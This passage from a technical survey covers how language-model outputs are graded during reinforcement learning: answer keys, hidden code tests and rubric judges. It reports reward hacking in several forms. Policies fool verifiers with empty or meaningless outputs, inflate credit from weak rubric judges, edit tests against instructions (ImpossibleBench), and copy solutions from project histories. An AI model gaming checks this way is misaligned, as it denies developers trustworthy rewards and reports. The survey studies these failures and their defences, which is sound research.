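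A grader can also have a serious weakness even when the gap is large. In the toy model with persuasive wrong outputs, filtering by the grader's verdicts would initially gain 40 points, but those outputs later take over. Similarly, Raychev and colleagues found that training with more accurate judges often produced worse policies.

To monitor training with the gap, a developer therefore has to measure it again on the policy's latest outputs, using labels from a source that doesn't share the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that the judge can do little to reduce the number of labels needed once the policy's answers are right as often as the judge's verdicts.

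## Grading with reference answers

A developer can give a weak grader information that the policy doesn't have. The most common kind is an answer key, which lists the correct answer to each question. With a key, the grader only has to decide whether the policy's answer means the same as the correct one, instead of solving the problem itself. How hard this is depends more on the form of the answer than on the difficulty of the problem.

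### How a grader compares answers

The grader first finds the final answer in the policy's output. This is easier if the prompt specifies where the answer should go, for example between two tags, because a program can then ignore the other numbers in the solution. The grader then normalises the answer by removing characters that don't affect its meaning, such as spaces and dollar signs, and compares it with the reference answer.

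Suppose the answer key contains 7/4 and the policy writes 1.75. A program that compares the strings character by character rejects this correct answer, but one that parses both as mathematical expressions can subtract one from the other, get zero and accept it.

Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of $0.5\pi$ and 90° in a geometry problem. Programmers can write a rule for each case, but they are unlikely to think of them all. The alternative is a model-based verifier, a language model that reads the policy's answer and the reference answer and decides whether they match.

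A developer can also make the comparison easier by restricting the form of the answer. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, requires a Python function that returns an object of a stated type, often an integer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. This leaves the grader little to interpret, but it excludes questions whose answers don't fit this format.

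### Judges with good and bad references

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance, with some general mathematics and reasoning. Analysts with finance degrees marked the responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then marked the same responses with no reference, with an answer the judge had written itself, or with one written by a person.

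Agreement with the analysts is given here as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

| Judge | All questions: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Questions the judge got wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
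| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a human reference answer, every judge was poor at grading answers to questions it had got wrong itself. GPT-4o graded those questions about as well as the others when it was given a reference. This matters when a policy has become more capable than its judge, because the policy will often be right where the judge would be wrong.

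A good reference can also make up for a large difference in ability. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the analysts more often when given human references (0.63) than GPT-4o did when using its own answers as references (0.52). But in a second test, where judges had to pick the correct response from a pair, GPT-4o with its own references scored higher (0.64) than Qwen with human ones (0.56).

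The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.69 when judges were given human references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with references edited to be wrong. A reference taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so a plausible wrong answer did far more harm than an irrelevant one. The wrong references mostly made judges reject correct responses.

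### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested rule-based verifiers on solutions to problems from four mathematical training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, which agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult set. On a set of general science questions, one popular program accepted 47% of correct answers.

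The rules also rejected correct answers more often when stronger models wrote them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models could solve and whose answers the rules misjudged. Even with a perfect answer key, a grader can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, because the policy starts to give correct answers in forms the rules can't recognise.

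If these errors were random, learning should take only about a sixth longer, since $J$ is about 0.86. In practice, the rejected answers tend to have particular forms. A policy can learn to avoid a rejected format, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, but some problems may have answers with no natural form that the rules accept, and the policy can't learn from those problems however long it trains.

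Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier to recover some of the rejected answers. Rules check each answer first, and a language model rechecks those that fail. This language model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and they had not trained it for the task. They used the verifier to train a Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters on competition problems. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Longer training did not close the gap, which is consistent with the idea that the rules had made some problems useless for learning. On the science questions, where the rules missed more correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points.

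*Reasoning over mathematical objects* likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to verify.

### When the policy fools a verifier that has the key

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the hybrid by training its language model to verify answers. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, the model now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet the policy trained with this better verifier did worse, with a best average of 55.6%. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the same outputs scored worse when GPT-4o graded them. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The rules did not prevent this, because any answer they rejected went to the language model, which could still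 accept it.

The untrained verifier had similar weaknesses. When the researchers tested it with meaningless symbols, it accepted 23.6% of them, but the policy never learned to exploit this. They suspect their policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a successful run with one policy doesn't show that the same verifier will be safe with a stronger one.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem in much larger judges. They noticed it when a training run collapsed. The policy's outputs had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens with no real solution, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer. In later tests, many open and commercial models accepted such outputs, in some cases more than half the time. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts,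 did not reliably help.

The two studies differ on how vulnerable large models are. The same Qwen judge accepted an average of 1.2% of the deceptive answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, but 51.4% of the empty outputs on one of Zhao and colleagues' question sets. The prompts may account for part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that judges were much harder to fool when the prompt left out the question, and Huang and colleagues describe adding the question only for verifiers trained for the task. But without the question, a judge may be unable to determine whether 90° and $0.5\pi$ are equivalent.

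Both studies also found defences. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted almost no empty outputs and still agreed closely with people. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted up to about 5% on one set of open-domain questions. These tests used a fixed list of empty outputs, which is easier to withstand than a policy that keeps searching for new ones.

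Huang and colleagues tested their defence in training by replacing the verifier that writes out its reasoning with a 3-billion-parameter one that gives its verdict directly. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. One explanation they offer is that deceptive answers can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which the replacement doesn't produce. However, GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, since Zhao and colleagues got it to accept some kinds of empty output up to 35% of the time.

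### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another approach is to remove the verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriFree, a method in which the policy writes only its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. The trainer then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ after the reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer.

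This gives the same average reward as checking for an exact match. If only $y^*$ counts as correct, the expected reward for a piece of reasoning is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time after certain reasoning. An exact-match verifier gives that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. Removing this randomness makes the updates less noisy. It also gives the policy something to learn from when all its sampled answers would have been wrong, because some of its reasoning will have made the reference answer more likely than the rest.

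The direction of the update, before the trainer subtracts a baseline, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\pi(y^* \mid x,z)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z \mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^* \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

One gradient makes helpful reasoning more common, and the other makes the policy more likely to give the reference answer after that reasoning. The second gradient is weighted by the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning, so it has little effect when the reasoning leads to a different answer. If the policy's reasoning leads to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, training does little to encourage the policy to write 6 anyway. Some earlier methods gave the second gradient full weight regardless of the reasoning.

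Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with training against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 59.8% before training, 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier. For the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter policies, the two methods worked about equally well. The verifier runs also penalised formatting errors and answers of the wrong length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the verifier.

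VeriFree has no judge that a policy could trick into accepting a wrong answer. The policy could still raise its reward by memorising the answer to each training question, since $\pi(y^* \mid x,z)$ would then be high regardless of the reasoning $z$.

The method also assumes that the correct answer can be written only one way. If the key says 7/4 and the policy would write 7/4 with probability 0.05 and 1.75 with probability 0.90, its reward is 0.05 even though it would be right 95% of the time. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics key improved results slightly, so this was a minor problem there. It would be more serious for long answers. A policy that gives each reference token a probability of 0.9 has about a 53% chance of writing a six-token answer exactly, but less than one chance in a billion of reproducing 200 tokens. The training set contained only answers shorter than seven tokens.

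### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Comparing final answers leaves the reasoning unchecked. A policy asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out both sixes and get 1/4, which is correct. The grader gives it full reward, and GRPO makes every step of the solution more likely, including the invalid one. Other problems can correct this, because the same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. An invalid method becomes more common only if it gives the right answer more often than the policy's other methods.

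The risk is therefore greatest when answers are easy to guess. Random guessing earns full reward on half of yes-or-no questions, but on only about one in 1,000 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The answer-checking run in the Gemini experiment used problems of this kind, so guessing rarely earned a reward. When the task is to write a proof, the grader has to read the reasoning, because the reasoning is what the task asks for.

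Many other tasks have no short answer to compare with a reference. Krumdick and colleagues took only mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, because its other categories include requests such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, which has many good versions. A reference post could still show a judge what good writing looks like.

### When the key is wrong

Reference answers are only as good as the people or models that wrote them. GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. In one, a sign error led GPT-4 to give a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3.

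The effect on training depends on whether the policy makes the same mistake. If none of its eight answers is 0, the policy learns nothing from the question. If two answers contain the sign error and six are correct, GRPO gives the wrong ones an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones −0.58, so training reinforces the mistake. Answer keys written by language models are probably riskier, since models often make the same mistakes.

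Problems written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12 that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 147, or 42%. The proportion was similar in the hardest tier, at 19 of 50.

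Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The old version had therefore underestimated the models but could still rank them roughly. Wrong answer keys do more harm in training, because a policy gets no reward for a correct answer when the key is wrong.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, and its error rate may not apply to the easier problems that make up most training sets. But answer keys are harder to check when the questions are harder. When a strong policy's answers repeatedly differ from the key, the developer has to find out which is wrong and may need another strong model's help. If that model makes the same mistakes as the key, the check will miss them.

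## Grading code with hidden tests

Two correct programs for the same task may have almost no lines in common, so a grader can't compare them with an answer key. It can instead run each program on some inputs and check the results against the outputs a correct program should give. A short script can do this, even for programs far beyond anything it could generate.

### From submission to verdict

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat grading with hidden tests as the established way to train models to write correct code. Suppose the task is to list the elements two lists share, without repeats and in ascending order.

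1. The policy reads the task, usually with an example or two, and writes a program.
2. The grader runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, on a hidden input such as [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2].
3. The grader compares the output with the stored answer, [2, 3]. A different output, a crash or a run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure.
4. After repeating this for every test, the grader gives a reward of 1 if the program passed them all and 0 otherwise.

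The stored answers usually come from running a program already known to be correct. As with an answer key, the grader's advantage comes from work somebody did in advance. Some tasks, such as ordering jobs so that each comes after those it depends on, have many correct outputs. For these, the grader needs a small extra program to check whether an output meets the requirements.

### How much 100 passes show

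Tests sample what a program should do. If a wrong program fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of possible inputs, and the tests are independent random draws from those inputs, it passes $n$ tests with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A program that fails each test with probability 2% passes 100 out of 100 tests about 13% of the time. Lowering its chance of passing every test to 1% takes 228 tests. If a policy writes eight such programs for one prompt, and their failures are unrelated, there is about a 68% chance that at least one passes all 100 tests and gets full reward.

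A program that fails on 3% of inputs would pass 100 tests less than 5% of the time, so 100 passes are good evidence of a failure rate below 3%. But this applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The program could be wrong every time on behaviour the tests don't exercise, and only a proof against a formal specification could cover every input.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a gap. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a naive program walks each path separately. Randomly generated trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program needs on the order of a million steps. If the tree is a single long chain, the program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. Adding more random trees to the tests would almost never expose the problem.

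Optimisation makes gaps like this much more important. Suppose 99% of a policy's wrong programs have an ordinary bug that shows up on 10% of random inputs, while 1% have a corner-case bug that no random input triggers. After 100 random tests, only about 3 in 100,000 of the programs with ordinary bugs survive, but all those with corner-case bugs do. Programs with corner-case bugs then make up over 99% of the wrong programs that earn a reward, and another 100 random tests would remove almost none of them. Training on these rewards makes such programs more common. The formula also assumes that a program's failures are independent of which tests the grader uses, but the policy has been learning from those tests during training.

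### Wrong programs that passed early test suites

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind team measured how often test suites accepted wrong programs. They sampled many programs for each problem from a 1-billion-parameter model. For each test suite, they picked 50 problems that the model had apparently solved and checked one accepted program per problem by hand.

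| Test suite | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, added tests | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, so they depend on how often the model writes correct programs as well as on the tests. The researchers added tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems with too few tests. These steps almost eliminated wrong outputs among the accepted programs, but many slow programs still passed, probably because small changes to a short input rarely produce a large or awkward one. Li and colleagues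 also note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the share of wrong programs among those accepted, as one would expect if drawing more samples finds more wrong programs that the tests fail to catch.

A year later, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus, a system that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. In one example, the common-elements task, ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements correctly but then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Python often happens to return small numbers from a set in ascending order, so the program passed the original tests. It failed when both input lists were [6, 8, 1]. Across 26 models, the new tests lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. Two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT on the original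 tests scored higher than it on the new ones, so weak tests can mislead a developer about which of two models is better.

### Better tests and their effect on training

Contest organisers rarely publish their full test suites, so developers increasingly have models write tests. Early automatic methods produced many invalid ones. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million of the AlphaCode team's generated tests and found that only 67.1% met the problems' stated constraints. An invalid test might, for example, include jobs that depend on one another in a loop, so that no valid order exists. Partly because of such tests, the test suites for more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems rejected at least 90% of correct programs. In *VerifierBench* (2026), some of the programs that models wrote to check AI agents' work had the same fault and rejected every case they received.

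Wang and colleagues reduced such errors by having a model write one program that generates inputs and another that checks whether they are valid. The method of He and colleagues instructs a model to imagine flawed solutions and write inputs that would break them. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected actual programs that passed some tests but not all, then had a model write tests that these programs failed. They grouped the tests by which programs each one caught and kept a varied selection.

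All three teams trained policies on their tests and measured success on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems:

| Study | Policy | Problems | Trained on earlier tests | Trained on stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 105 selected | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |
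| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | All | 65.4% | 67.8% |

The gains are consistent but small. In He and colleagues' experiment, the policy started at 38.5%, so training on the earlier tests made it slightly worse. The difference between the two trained policies was only two or three problems, although it grew to eight when each policy had ten attempts. The studies differ on which method is best. When Zhang and colleagues recreated He and colleagues' tests, training on them gave 65.3%, no better than the 65.8% from asking a model to write tests.

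The quality of tests seems to matter separately from their number. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared training on 16 generated tests per problem with 16 of the original ones, and found that the generated tests produced longer-lasting improvement on medium and hard problems. In *ATGen* (2025), a code model's pass rate kept rising with tests from one generator but stayed low and flat with tests from a weaker one.

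Bad tests can do much more harm than these small differences suggest. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added problems with weak tests to an otherwise clean training set, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly midway through training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by contrast, wrongly accepted programs persisted but did not become more common. The results probably differ because the policy found a type of wrong program that passed reliably in the first case but not in the second.

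Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward to reduce the effect of invalid tests. A program that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and any other earns 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. If every program fails an invalid test, the policy can still learn from differences on the remaining tests. The change raised the score from 67.8% to 68.4%.

How well a test suite works also depends on who wrote the programs. Of the programs that He and colleagues' tests accepted, 93% of GPT-4o's were correct, but only 79% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's were. Some of this gap must arise because the smaller model wrote fewer correct programs. But the kinds of mistakes differ too. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of people's. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by models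 missed bugs in human programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. A suite that catches the current policy's mistakes may therefore miss those of a later policy, even if both make the same number.

Adding tests isn't enough to fix a test suite. Chambon and colleagues point out that when a program labeled "correct" fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. They added 430,215 correctness tests but kept only 2,723 of 12,275 problems after removing doubtful cases.

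### Two audits of tests from real software projects

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. For each task, the grader runs tests that failed before the original developers fixed the problem and others that should keep passing. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can be a poor standard for judging other fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name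 wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), and OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30%. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that accepted incomplete work, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both figures may be too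 low, since neither group reviewed the tasks the filter passed.

The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, and others may come from guesswork or access to the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

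### Why defects matter more for stronger policies

Suppose 10 tasks in a set of 100 have tests that reject correct programs. A policy that solves 40 of the 90 sound tasks has 60 failures, and bad tests cause a sixth of them. If the policy improves and solves 85, it has 15 failures, and the same 10 tests now cause two thirds of them. A developer who selects harder training tasks by keeping those the policy often fails will therefore collect the broken ones too, much as OpenAI did on purpose.

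A broken task has no effect on GRPO training as long as every attempt fails. But if one of eight attempts happens to use the function name that the tests expect, training strongly reinforces that attempt and discourages the other seven, which may be equally correct. The policy then earns reward for guessing or remembering the original code, which a stronger policy is more likely to do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on the project's release notes.

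### Passing tests that contradict the task

A model may also pass a test by doing something it knows the developer doesn't want. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests contradict the written task to measure how often this happens. They had Claude Sonnet 4 either change one expected output or add a test that conflicted with an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the original developers' fix failed the altered tests. The models could see and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, but their instructions put the written task first and told them to leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore meant the model had violated the instructions.

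GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered output and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter, it passed only 2.9% of those with an altered output. More capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

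On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's violation rate from 92% to 1%, but a similar change to the prompt on SWE-bench reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and report a faulty task lowered the SWE-bench rate to 9%. Language models that monitored the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

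When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero, but performance on the ordinary tasks also dropped somewhat. This is a good reason to hide tests during training as well, though the protection is probably weaker there. Across all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate on SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. Training gives feedback on every attempt through the reward, so a policy can gradually adapt to tests it never sees.

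## Grading with rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should include and avoid. It splits the hard judgement of how good a response is into yes-or-no questions that a judge can answer one at a time. A doctor can write a rubric for medical advice, which a grader can't run like a program and can rarely match to a single entry in an answer key.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The judge records $g_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ holds for the response and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. With weights $w_k$, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

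$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one gets a reward of 1.

An example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The table shows how two hypothetical responses score on four of the rubric's seven criteria. Response A recommends all 780 mEq without a warning. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but skips the calculation.

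| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | +5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | +5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | +4 | no | yes |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection | −1 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

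The judge needs no medical training to fill in this table. But response A gives dangerous advice and still earns a third of the reward, because the rubric gives the formula the same weight as the dose.

Checking a final answer against a key is a special case of rubric grading in which the rubric has one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than giving each criterion a fixed weight, but it makes a reward harder to trace to particular criteria.

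### Who writes the criteria

Researchers used rubrics for evaluating models before they used them for training. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Its rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria.

Experts can give a judge the facts it needs by including them in the criteria. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instruct the model that writes the rubrics to make each criterion checkable by a grader who doesn't know the subject. For example, a judge can apply "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" only if it knows who won, so the criterion should list the winners. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge also sees a source passage hidden from the policy, such as an extract from a technical report.

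Physicians' time is expensive, so developers often have a strong model write the rubric from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources by training a Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others:

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
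| Rubric by OpenAI's o3-mini, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written from reference answers did about as well as the physicians' own. Without references, the ability of the model writing the rubrics made little difference. In a similar run, rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model brought the score to 31.9%, nearly the same as with o3-mini's rubrics. Most of the gain over a plain rating therefore seems to come from simply having a list of criteria, and expert knowledge adds about four points more. But criteria written for each prompt worked better than four generic ones, such as whether the response is concise.

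Rubrics also helped a small judge. On a separate set of medical prompts, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0% without a rubric and 26.7% with one, and the second score was higher than those of policies trained with larger judges and no rubric. Adding a rubric to a 14-billion-parameter judge improved the score very little, so the benefit did not vary smoothly with judge size.

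These results share a weakness because the same judge, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), supplied the training rewards in the main experiments and graded the trained policies. A policy that learned to exploit this judge would also get a higher test score.

### When the judge credits missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, designed their study to separate real improvement from exploitation of the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but was not used in training.

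Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Let $N_k = 1$ if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

summed over all test prompts. Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and all three panel members reject four of them. The exploitation rate is then 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, so the rate probably understates the errors.

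| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 19% and 28% |

GPT-4o-mini looked much more reliable before training. On the starting policy's medical responses, it agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and gave credit that the panel refused on only 10.3%. The first measured exploitation rate was already almost four times that 10.3%, because that rate covers only newly credited criteria, where mistakes in the policy's favour are concentrated.

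With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's reward for the medical policy levelled off at around 0.38 after about 250 steps and then fell to 0.36. When genuine improvement slows, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits, so some of the rise in the exploitation rate would have happened even if the policy had not become better at fooling the judge.

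HealthBench gave an outside check, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

Some of gpt-oss-120b's disagreements with the panel may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had graded, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 of 80 in both fields. GPT-4o-mini scored only modestly lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, even though it led to much more exploitation. A developer comparing the two on a fixed test might well have chosen GPT-4o-mini because it was cheaper.

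The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. For example, a response might name the bicarbonate formula but never apply it. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied, or a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general discussion of the topic in place of the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training.

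### Larger policies with the same weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% for all three sizes and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger policies earned more reward from the panel, so their responses were better overall, but about the same share of their new credits was undeserved.

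This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence when optimized against the same reward model. A policy with more than four times as many parameters was no better at exploiting the judge, at least by this measure. But each size had only one run, and all three policies came from the same model family. The largest policy was also weaker than the panel, so the panel could still detect most of its false credits. A developer training a leading model may not have a stronger panel available.

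### A stopping signal from the policy

The self-internalisation gap needs no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions, alongside the prompt $x$, and sample responses. They then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x)-\log \pi(o \mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

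Here $|o|$ is the response's length in tokens. If a response's average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements unprompted, the gap moves towards zero.

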